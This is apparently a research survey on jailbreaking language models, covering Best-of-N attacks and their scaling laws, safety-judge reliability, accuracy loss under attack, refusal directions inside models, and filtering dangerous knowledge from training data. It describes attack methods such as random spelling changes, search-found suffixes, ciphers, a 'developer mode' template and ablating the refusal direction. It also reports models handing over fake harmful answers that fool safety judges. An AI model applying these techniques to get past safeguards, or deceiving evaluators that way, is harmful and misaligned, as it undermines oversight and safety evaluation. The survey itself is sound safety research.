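Attackers don't need a well-chosen context if they can try enough random ones. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of 159 HarmBench requests and drew one answer to each altered version. With up to 10,000 versions per request, the attack success rate was 89% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. Repeating the unaltered requests 500 times was much less effective than using 500 altered versions, so the changes themselves contributed to the attack's success.

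Hughes and colleagues drew 100 more answers to each successful prompt to test whether it worked reliably. At a temperature of 1, the share of harmful answers ranged from 14.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even on a prompt that had already worked, then, a harmful answer was usually the less likely result.

These percentages also exaggerate how well the random changes worked in general, because a prompt that has succeeded once is more likely than average to succeed again. Suppose that 1% of the altered prompts give a harmful answer 50% of the time and the rest do so 0.1% of the time. The average over all the prompts is only about 0.6%. But about five in six successes come from the risky 1%, so drawing again from a successful prompt gives a harmful answer about 42% of the time.

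Hughes and colleagues found no clear relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the requests. This finding is hard to explain if each change must provide evidence that a harmful answer belongs in the text. Mismatched generalisation fits it better, because a small change could move a request outside what safety training covered.

Some requests were consistently harder than others. Ranking them by the number of tries needed gave similar orders for most pairs of models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. These differences in difficulty largely determine how the success rate grows with more tries.

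Hughes and colleagues found that the growth roughly followed a power law:

−log(attack success rate) = a × N^(−b)

where N is the number of altered versions and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. From the first 1,000 versions, they could predict the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended up with high success rates, which suggests that the power law does not hold exactly.

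How they collected the data may also have affected the fitted curves. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* points out that they drew answers in batches of 60 and stopped trying a request once it succeeded. This makes the exponents harder to estimate than if they had drawn the same number of independent answers to every request.

### Why success can grow slowly or quickly

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, explain how both slow and fast growth can arise from differences between requests. Let P be the probability that one answer to a given request is safe. The chance that k independent answers are all safe is P^k. If Π_k is the attack success rate with k tries, averaging over requests gives

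1 − Π_k = E[P^k]

where E means the average. For large k, P^k is tiny unless P is close to its highest value, so the safest requests determine how quickly the remaining failures disappear.

Halder and colleagues describe these requests with three numbers. The highest value that P can approach is p̂, which they write as e^(−μ). Near that limit, the share of requests with P of at least p̂(1 − ε) is approximately c × ε^ν for small ε. A larger ν means that fewer requests lie very close to the limit. The remaining share of failures is then approximately

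1 − Π_k ≈ c × Γ(ν + 1) × e^(−μk) × k^(−ν)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole.

The formula follows in three steps:

1. Divide every P by p̂ and call the result Q, so that Q can reach 1. Then E[P^k] = p̂^k × E[Q^k], and p̂^k is the factor e^(−μk).
2. A request with Q = 1 − ε survives k tries with a relative chance of about e^(−kε). This is negligible unless ε is of the order of 1/k, and the share of requests that close to the limit is of the order of c × k^(−ν).
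3. Adding up the contributions at every distance from the limit gives the integral of e^(−s) × s^ν over positive s, with s = kε. That integral is Γ(ν + 1).

If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, then p̂ = 1 and μ = 0. The exponential factor disappears, and failures fall as a power of k, the number of tries. More tries always help, but some requests always need far more of them.

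If p̂ is below 1, even the safest request has a fixed chance of producing a harmful answer on every try, so the probability of getting no harmful answer falls exponentially with the number of tries. With p̂ = 0.9, the probability that the safest request produces no harmful answer in 22 tries is at most 0.9^22, or about 0.10.

For example, suppose P is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of requests that survive k tries is then exactly 1/(k + 1). If an attack multiplies every P by 0.9, the share becomes 0.9^k/(k + 1).

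| Tries | Requests still unbroken, no ceiling | Requests still unbroken, ceiling of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| 22 | 4.3% | 0.43% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.00003% |

The attack hardly changes the result of a single try, but it makes at least one harmful answer in 100 tries almost certain. On the safest requests, 90% of individual answers are still safe. Exponential growth in the success rate is therefore not evidence that harmful answers have become the most probable.

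Halder and colleagues found signs of both kinds of growth in real models. They drew up to 128 answers to each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. Without an attack, most requests to Llama-3.2-3B had a measured safe probability at or near 1. Under GCG, its upper limit was about 0.9, and the success rate rose faster than a power law. They saw similar changes under GCG and AutoDAN in Llama and Olmo models with up to 70 billion parameters. One of OpenAI's GPT models stayed close to a power law even under attack.

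Their deeper explanation uses a spin glass, a model from physics in which many small magnets interact at random and can settle into many different clusters of arrangements. Each arrangement represents an answer, and one cluster contains the unsafe answers. An attack acts like a magnetic field that pulls the magnets towards the unsafe cluster. A weak field produces a power law, and a strong one produces exponential growth. The spin glass shows one way an attack could cause the change, but it matches real language models only qualitatively. The formula for E[P^k] does not depend on the spin glass.

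### Is the fast growth an effect of small test sets?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and the explanation of the exponential growth. Any test set has a hardest request. Once an attacker has made enough tries to break almost all the others, the measured failure rate depends on that request alone and falls exponentially, even if a larger test set would have contained much harder requests.

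The size of the effect depends on how requests are distributed near perfect safety. If P is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the hardest of 520 requests will have a harm probability of roughly 1/520, or 0.002, and the exponential fall will begin after about 500 tries. If the exponent ν is 3 instead and c is still 1, the hardest request will have a harm probability of about 0.12. A test with 520 requests would then show an apparent ceiling near 0.9, even though none exists.

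Adding requests can distinguish these explanations, because only an apparent ceiling would move towards 1 as the number of requests grew. Biroli ran a version of this test on random subsets drawn from 400 AdvBench requests. The exponential fall began later in larger subsets, as expected from an effect of the test set's size.

This does not settle what happened in Halder and colleagues' experiments. Biroli mostly added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, and ran a smaller test with random changes to the request's characters. The theory assumes that every altered version is independent of the others, so it does not cover searches such as GCG and AutoDAN. A search might create a real ceiling by making the model less likely to refuse every request. Repeating the subset test on those attacks would show whether it does.

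Biroli's alternative to the power law begins with the harm probability of a single altered request:

p = min(1, e^(−α − η/T))

Here T is the sampling temperature, α measures how well the model resists a particular request however it is altered, and η is an extra barrier that varies at random between altered versions. Across requests, α follows a bell curve, and the average size of η also varies. Five numbers describe the whole pattern for a given model.

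In this theory, the number of requests near perfect safety falls faster than any fixed power of the distance from perfect safety. The exponent in the scaling law therefore keeps rising as the attacker makes more tries. In Biroli's measurements, it rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. A rising exponent would also explain why the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low for the models easiest to break.

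Biroli fitted the theory to at most 100 altered versions per request and predicted the failure rate for up to 10,000 versions. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models tested, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for a method based on the Beta distribution.

The theory also gives an estimate of how probable a harmful answer can become. Since η is never negative, no random alteration can raise the harm probability of a request above e^(−α). For a request with the average value of α, the fitted limits at a temperature of 1 are:

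| Model | Highest harm probability under random changes |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base model | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, aligned | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, aligned | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, aligned | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B, aligned | 0.07 |

For Llama, a lucky alteration can make a harmful answer more likely than not. For Gemma, a harmful answer remains improbable even under the best alteration, so an attacker has to sample repeatedly. These limits are approximate because Biroli had to replace the sharp cut-off with a gradual one to fit the data. A deliberately designed template might also exceed them.

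They also depend heavily on the judge. The judge used for these fits marked 4.4% of a set of answers as unsafe, while a stricter judge marked 0.3% of the same answers. In a human audit of answers from Qwen2.5-3B, only 14% of the first judge's "unsafe" verdicts were correct, compared with 79% of the stricter judge's. On the hardest request in the set, that model took about 100 tries to produce an answer the first judge marked unsafe. The theory predicts it would take about 20,000 tries with the stricter judge.

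Nguyen and colleagues do not establish how many of the extra successes under repeated sampling are real and how many are incoherent answers that the judge wrongly counted as successes. To test this properly, people would need to read the rare answers that the result depends on.

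## Are jailbroken answers as competent as ordinary ones?

Under some attacks, a model's answers are about as accurate as its ordinary ones, and under others they are nearly worthless. Poor answers only support the view that jailbroken outputs are a separate kind of behaviour if the same attack text lowers quality less on harmless questions of similar difficulty.

### Why counting refusal phrases overstates success

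Early studies often counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked a stock refusal phrase. This check is easy to run, but an answer can avoid refusing and still be useless. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates the request into languages the model knows poorly. Across three open models, it succeeded 96.0% of the time by the refusal-phrase check, but only 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed just translated the request back into English. Averaged over eight attacks, the success rate was 68.3% by the refusal-phrase check and 26.8% by the language model's judgement.

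The problem persists with stronger models. Halder and colleagues also found that phrase counting gave higher jailbreak success rates than a model judge did, in tests that included Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Human labels show a similar pattern. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used 330 answers that GPT-4o mini gave under eight attacks. None of the answers was a refusal, but people labelled only 73 of them (22%) as successful jailbreaks.

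Phrase counting occasionally underestimates an attack's success rate instead of overestimating it. For a persuasion-based attack on one model, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 92% by counting phrases and 100% with the model judge. A harmful answer that includes an apology or a warning could match the list of refusal phrases and be counted as a refusal.

### Scoring willingness and usefulness separately

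Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a judge that gives no credit for merely complying. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5. Incoherent text with the lowest rating on both scores zero, the same as a refusal.

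Souly and colleagues compared their StrongREJECT judge and several older ones with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase counting scored answers 0.48 too high on average, while StrongREJECT scored them only 0.01 too high. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase counting's ranking of the attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank attacks higher when people rated them less effective. StrongREJECT has held up fairly well since then. On Mu's two sets of labelled answers, it agreed with people 89.5% and 93.0% of the time, second among six judges.

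With this judge, most of 37 published attacks scored poorly on GPT-4o, averaging below 0.20, though the best averaged 0.74. A low average can come from refusals or from poor answers, so Souly and colleagues ran two tests where refusals were not a factor. They applied the attacks to harmful requests put to Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse, and to harmless exam questions put to GPT-4o. In both tests, the attacks that best prevented refusals in ordinary models tended to lower answer quality the most.

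Neither test involved a refusal to overcome, so the attack text itself must have made the tasks harder. There is therefore much less reason to attribute poor answers to a special jailbroken state. The link between preventing refusals and lowering quality is less certain, because Souly and colleagues measured refusals by counting refusal phrases. An attack that makes a model produce gibberish also eliminates those phrases, so it would seem to be very good at preventing refusals.

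### Measuring the loss with checkable answers

A convincing answer can still be wrong, and checking dangerous instructions takes expertise. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this difficulty by making models refuse questions that have known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems and some harder competition problems, and induced refusals in three ways:

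- They told the model in its system prompt to refuse the subject.
- They fine-tuned the model on examples of refusals.
- They reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's existing safety training made it refuse. They called this set EvilMath. A matching set, UnicornMath, used subjects such as mythical creatures, to check that unusual wording alone did not defeat the model.

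They then attacked the models and calculated

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under attack) / original accuracy

Original accuracy is the model's accuracy before the researchers made it refuse. Accuracy under attack counts only the problems the model answers. If a model originally solved 94% of the problems and gets 47% of its answers right under attack, the tax is 50%, however many problems it still refuses.

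The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Many-shot prompting, fine-tuning the refusals away and adding a contrary instruction to the system prompt all reduced accuracy only a little. How often an attack got past the refusals had no clear relationship to how much it reduced accuracy. On EvilMath, several attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer, two of them more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

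The largest losses may be partly an artefact of the rewriting. If the rewriting model drops a number or changes a condition, the target model may solve the altered problem correctly and still be marked wrong. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to change only the text around the question, but language models don't always follow such instructions.

Attacks that barely reduce accuracy are better evidence about the two readings. After many-shot prompting, a model that had been refusing mathematics problems solved them about as well as it had before it started refusing. If a separate mode produced those answers, it would have to be about as good at mathematics as the ordinary one. It is simpler to suppose that the same abilities produced both sets of answers. The many-shot evidence is weaker for biosecurity, where fewer than 20% of attempts got past the refusals set by the system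 prompt, because the questions that were answered may have been unusually easy or hard.

Real harmful tasks give a similar result. *AgentHarm* (2024) used one simple attack template to test models as agents, which carry out a task over several steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 82% on harmless counterparts. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9% respectively.

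When attackers change the model itself, the effect on competence also depends on the method. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compares three such methods, all of which produced nearly maximal harmful compliance. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on harmful answers cut the score on one science test from 51.8% to 32.5%, while suppressing an internal signal linked to refusal left the score almost unchanged at 52.2%.

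### Does the loss persist in stronger models?

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about as high for Llama 3.1 405B as for Llama 3.1 8B. Newer results show that the tax clearly falls as models become more capable. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 attacks to five of Anthropic's Claude models, and 19 of the attacks used ciphers to disguise the text. The test questions were harmless and multiple-choice, mostly in biology, so the results measure how the attack text affects competence, not whether it overcomes a refusal.

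For each attack, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the model to work through the question and kept the best result. They did the same without an attack. The table compares the weakest model with the strongest, Opus 4.6 set to its maximum reasoning effort:

| Test | Haiku 4.5, no attack | Haiku 4.5, average under attack | Opus 4.6, no attack | Opus 4.6, average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
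| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Virology | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Multi-step cloning problems | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its original accuracy and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Without the cloning problems, Opus's average loss would be about 3.5%. Every model above Haiku 4.5 lost only a few per cent under attacks without ciphers. Even Haiku lost almost no accuracy under attacks that used suffixes found by computer search.

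These figures may understate the loss for an attacker who needs written instructions. In many of the tests, the model first reasoned about a disguised question and then saw the possible answers in plain text, so a model that failed to decode the question could still pick the most plausible answer.

An attack that barely reduces accuracy is evidence about refusal only if it works. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy independently of whether each attack succeeded, and most of the attacks no longer get past Anthropic's current filters. An ineffective suffix might leave accuracy unchanged because the model ignores it. One attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% and evaded the filters on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts. But those filters are separate classifiers that check the conversation, so evading them does not show that the attack changed the model's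 own tendency to refuse.

The loss was much larger in a preliminary test on longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave biology research tasks to an agent based on a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. Nine attacks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the ordinary questions. For the cipher attacks, they told the agent to write in cipher throughout, but it did so only part of the time. The simple template in *AgentHarm* had no such instruction, which may explain why it reduced performance so little.

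### Why some attacks lower the quality

The best-supported explanation is that the encoding is hard to read and write. In answers from three models that Zhu and colleagues examined, success at decoding the question correlated with accuracy at 0.79. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The difficulty of the encoding explains why the loss shrinks as models improve, and it fits the translation attack, since a model that barely knows a language will answer badly in it on any subject.

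Attack text may also distract the model from the question. Attacks that added more tokens reduced accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69, and this also held among the nine attacks without ciphers. Losses tended to be larger on tests where step-by-step reasoning helped most, perhaps because small errors compound. This pattern is uncertain because there were only five tests, and Nikolić and colleagues found no greater loss on harder mathematics. Length alone can't explain the losses, because their many-shot prompts contained 50 to 200 examples and reduced accuracy only a little. The processing that the added text requires probably matters more than its length.

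There is less evidence that quality falls because the prompt is unlike anything in the model's training data. Zhu and colleagues measured how unpredictable each attack prompt was to Sonnet 4.5 and found no significant relationship with the drop in quality. This is only weak evidence against this explanation, because unpredictability is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity. A long run of obscure symbols can be easy to predict once the pattern is clear, even if the model has rarely seen anything like it.

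All three explanations apply to harmless questions as much as harmful ones. But a model may also give a flawed answer because the request is harmful, even though it could answer correctly. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) gave more than 80 models an explicit choice between refusing a harmful request, complying, and giving a fake answer that only looked harmful. Many often chose the fake, though GPT-5 almost never did. When the researchers told models to write such fakes, they fooled every judge the researchers tried, including StrongREJECT.

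To check that these errors did not come from a lack of ability, the study took problems that each model had solved in UnicornMath form and presented the EvilMath versions with an instruction to answer deceptively. In most of the larger models, a simple classifier reading the internal activations could distinguish the resulting wrong answers from correct ones fairly well. In three of these models, the same kind of classifier flagged more than 99% of fake harmful answers and fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary requests.

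The models in these tests were either given the option of faking or told to fake, so the results do not show how often models fake under ordinary attacks. If they do, a judge will count the faked answer as a success, while a mathematics test will record it as lost competence.

Nikolić and colleagues compared attacked EvilMath questions with unattacked UnicornMath questions, so the 26% loss for Claude 3.5 Haiku combines the difficulty of the attack text with any effect of the harmful subject. Applying the same attacks to both sets would separate these effects. If accuracy fell equally on both, the attack text would be enough to explain the loss. A larger fall on EvilMath would suggest fake answers or a separate, less competent way of responding to harmful requests.

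## Is refusal a gate in front of an unchanged capability?

If a model can still do mathematics after an attack gets past its refusals, the ability must have been there while the model was refusing. Many researchers generalise from results like this to the view that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and skill, and safety training only adds a gate that turns harmful requests away. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes the argument that safety training is often a "wrapper" around capabilities it does not remove. This view fits the evidence that safety training mostly changed the opening words of older models' answers.

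The image of a gate combines three things that can vary separately:

- knowledge of a subject, such as how a toxin works;
- recognition that a request about it is harmful;
- the decision to refuse.

A model could refuse every question about toxins even if it had learned nothing about them. It could also detect that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. An attack could therefore work by disguising the harm or by stopping the model from refusing when it detects the harm, and neither would add to what the model has learned.

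### One direction that controls refusal

The best-known evidence for a gate comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, which gave them a direction in the space of possible activations. When they removed that direction from the activations, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

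Removing the direction had little effect on other abilities. In the largest model from each of five families, scores on a broad exam changed by at most 1.4 percentage points and scores on grade-school mathematics by at most 1.5. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss.

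Removing the refusal direction raised Qwen 7B's attack success rate on HarmBench requests from 7.0% to 79.2%. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, removing it raised the rate from zero to only 22.6% with the usual system prompt, but the rate reached 79.9% without the prompt. The system prompt must therefore have restrained Llama 2 in some way that did not depend on this direction.

Arditi and colleagues also examined a near-gibberish suffix of the kind found by computer search. In a small Qwen model, adding the suffix to harmful requests weakened the refusal direction to about the level seen on harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left the direction strong. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and the heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction now drew on the suffix instead of the harmful request. A string with no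 readable meaning could therefore work by keeping the request from reaching the refusal mechanism, without giving the model evidence about who is writing. But the analysis covers only one suffix and one model.

Preference training seems to suppress toxic language in a similarly superficial way. Lee and colleagues (2024) studied a model trained to be less toxic with direct preference optimisation. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) reports that this training added a small offset, spread over the model's layers, that steered it away from toxic outputs without erasing what produced them. Arditi and colleagues report that Lee's team could undo the change by rescaling a few of the model's weights. But toxicity is more a tendency than a body of knowledge, so this result does not show what happens to technical expertise.

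### Recognising harm and refusing it

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction they found might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to distinguish these possibilities. They recorded the activations of three open models at both the last token of the request and the last of the special tokens that follow it to mark the end of the user's turn.

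At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the special tokens that follow it, they grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse. So when a model answered a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the earlier position and those for accepted requests at the later one.

To test whether these groupings affected behaviour, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the correct answer was "No", a word that usually goes with refusing. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", so the model now judged the request to be harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The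 two directions had different effects on this question, even though either could make a model refuse a harmless request when the question wasn't added.

Fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing requests that it still recognises as harmful. After training on 50 to 400 examples of compliance, the models accepted new harmful requests, but the internal measure of harmfulness, taken at the end of the request, hardly changed.

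### What attack prompts change inside the model

Ball and colleagues tested whether attacks work by making requests seem less harmful. They gave four chat models 352 harmful requests, using 25 types of attack, and measured how closely the models' activations matched a harmfulness direction. In most models, successful attacks clearly lowered this measure at the end of the prompt, though the change was much smaller in MPT 7B.

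The size of the drop in perceived harmfulness did not match how often an attack succeeded. An attack that placed the request among poetry tasks caused one of the largest drops but succeeded only 32.7% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A role-play attack on Qwen1.5 14B succeeded 96.9% of the time with a smaller drop. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering perceived harmfulness may not be the only way to get past refusal.

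This comparison is hard to interpret because Ball and colleagues averaged only over the prompts that succeeded. A weak attack might succeed only on the few requests where it greatly lowers the harmfulness measure, and still show a large average drop. They also took the measurements at the token that marks the end of the user's turn, where Zhao and colleagues found a stronger signal of refusal than of harmfulness, so some of the drop may just be the refusal signal disappearing. When Ball and colleagues recomputed the harmfulness direction from all the tokens of the request, the drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

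Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness at the end of the request itself. The table shows how often the models still registered a request as harmful when an attack had succeeded:

| Model | Suffixes found by search | Persuasion | Hand-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

With suffixes, the request nearly always still registered as harmful, but the suffix blocked the refusal that would normally follow. Persuasion, which rewrites the request to include a reason to comply, often made it register as harmless. In those cases the model was probably responding as it would to any request that registered as harmless, which is what the continuation reading predicts. The figures for templates are harder to interpret, because a template's own wording may register as harmful whatever request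 it contains.

Even if attacks affect recognition differently, they seem to have something in common. Ball and colleagues calculated the average change that each type of attack made to the models' activations, then subtracted it while the models were under other types of attack. On prompts that had all succeeded before, the success rate fell to an average of less than 14% whichever attack the change came from, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random change of the same size. If attacks triggered several unrelated modes of behaviour, subtracting the change from one attack should not work so well against the others.

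### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Averages can hide differences between individual attacks, so Kumar and Ahuja (2026) tried to explain single cases in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. They paired each successful attack prompt with the plain request that the model had refused, then looked for the smallest set of internal changes that would make the model refuse the attack prompt too. Each change copied one feature at one token from the refused run into the successful one. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into parts that people can often interpret.

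For Llama-3.1-8B, about six changes were enough on average, while earlier methods generally failed even with 20. For Gemma-3-27B, about nine were enough, in the middle layers or later. In Llama's early layers, the most useful changes were to tokens in the user's request. In the middle layers, a growing share were to punctuation and the special tokens after the request, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal appears at the end of the prompt.

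In one example, a template got Llama to answer a request about illegal firearms by telling it that it was in a special developer mode. Two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless programming questions. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the template had hidden the harm and made the request resemble an ordinary coding question. The result was less clear in an early layer, where restoring the refusal took five changes, the last of which strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions.

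These results suggest that a model answering an attack prompt is internally quite close to refusing it. They fit the idea of a gate, but they don't rule out a separate mode, because a small internal change can make a model operate very differently. Kumar and Ahuja counted a refusal as restored when the first token matched the original refusal, and found some cases where this was misleading.

### Where the decision might be made

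Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, tried to locate the gate by comparing harmful requests with near-identical harmless ones. They ran a model on both, then repeated the harmful run with one component's activations copied from the harmless run. The component's score is the amount by which this moves the prediction for the next token towards the harmless one:

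score = distance before the change − distance after the change

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible tokens. Suppose the model starts with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time on the harmless request, but 20% and 80% of the time on the harmful one. The distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. If replacing a component makes each word 50% likely on the harmful request, the distance falls from 1.4 to 0.8, so the component's score is 0.6.

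Ganguli and Moraffah tested models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Middle layers scored about zero, late layers above zero and the last layer below zero. Within the late layers, most of the effect came from the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and little came from attention. Ganguli and Moraffah propose that early layers detect harm, late MLP blocks produce a signal of that harm, and a sparse set of neurons in the last layer uses the signal to determine whether the model answers.

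The evidence for this account is weak. No single group of neurons had a statistically significant effect. Ganguli and Moraffah take this as a sign that the gate is sparse, but it could equally mean that the decision is spread over many neurons. Several of the models were base models with no safety training, and none of the tests used attack prompts. The score also doesn't distinguish refusal from subject matter, because a model's answer about a cake will differ from its answer about a bomb even if it answers both questions.

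The two-stage account also relies on a detailed study of only one pair of requests. In that study, the model's most probable next token was "calor" before the intervention and, in two of the late layers, "shelter" afterwards. Neither looks like the start of a refusal or of a harmful answer. The last layer's negative score is also odd, because if all of that layer's activations came from the harmless run, the next-token prediction should match the harmless one exactly and the score should be as high as possible.

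### Several kinds of refusal

Later studies found more than one refusal direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including declining harmful requests, asking for missing information and admitting that a task is beyond the model. Each kind had its own direction, and the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

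Even so, strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect: the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected how they worded the refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues could suppress all kinds of refusal at once by removing a direction calculated from a mixture of them. Refusal therefore has a complex internal structure, but simple interventions can still control it.

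A more basic objection to all of these experiments is that they don't show where the harmful capability is stored or whether safety training altered it. If removing a component stops refusals, then refusal needs that component, but the capability could still be stored anywhere. Unchanged exam scores are only indirect evidence, since few exam questions test dangerous knowledge. Changing what a model has learned is a better way to find out what attacks draw on.

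### Models that never learned the material

If a harmful answer relies on knowledge from pretraining, an attack should not get it from a model that never had that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, which uses questions about relevant but relatively harmless biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

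The multiple-choice test left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Filtered, four versions | 34.0–36.8% | 24.4–26.8% | 43.2–44.8% |

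The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer separately. On multiple choice, they kept between half and two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models can learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, so rating each answer separately is probably the better measure of knowledge.

They then tried to elicit the missing knowledge. The filtered models held up well against a suffix attack and against prompts containing 16 example questions with answers, especially when the models rated each answer separately. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Qi and colleagues needed only six steps to remove most of Llama 2's refusals. The two studies measured different things, but we would expect this contrast if fine-tuning can remove a refusal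 quickly but has to teach missing knowledge from scratch.

These models had no refusal training, so the experiment does not show a jailbreak failing for lack of knowledge. A more direct test would train filtered and unfiltered models to refuse, attack both in the same way and compare the accuracy of their answers. Filtering also can't settle whether jailbroken answers come from a separate mode, because such a mode would need the same knowledge. The experiment does show that the knowledge comes from pretraining and that the attacks tested could do little to replace it.

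A prompt can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models, which lacked the facts, did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's processing of harmful material, made models worse at using the abstracts. No combination of defences held up when an attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with each question. An attacker who already has the right document gains less from the model, though a model that can search the web might find it without the attacker's help.

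### Filtering knowledge without losing refusal

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering training data becomes more effective as models grow. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, removing individual medical words and passages rather than whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance.

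The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, so a model can recognise and decline requests on a subject it knows very little about. Arditi and colleagues removed refusal and left knowledge almost unchanged. Together, the two experiments are stronger evidence that knowledge and refusal are separate than either would be alone.

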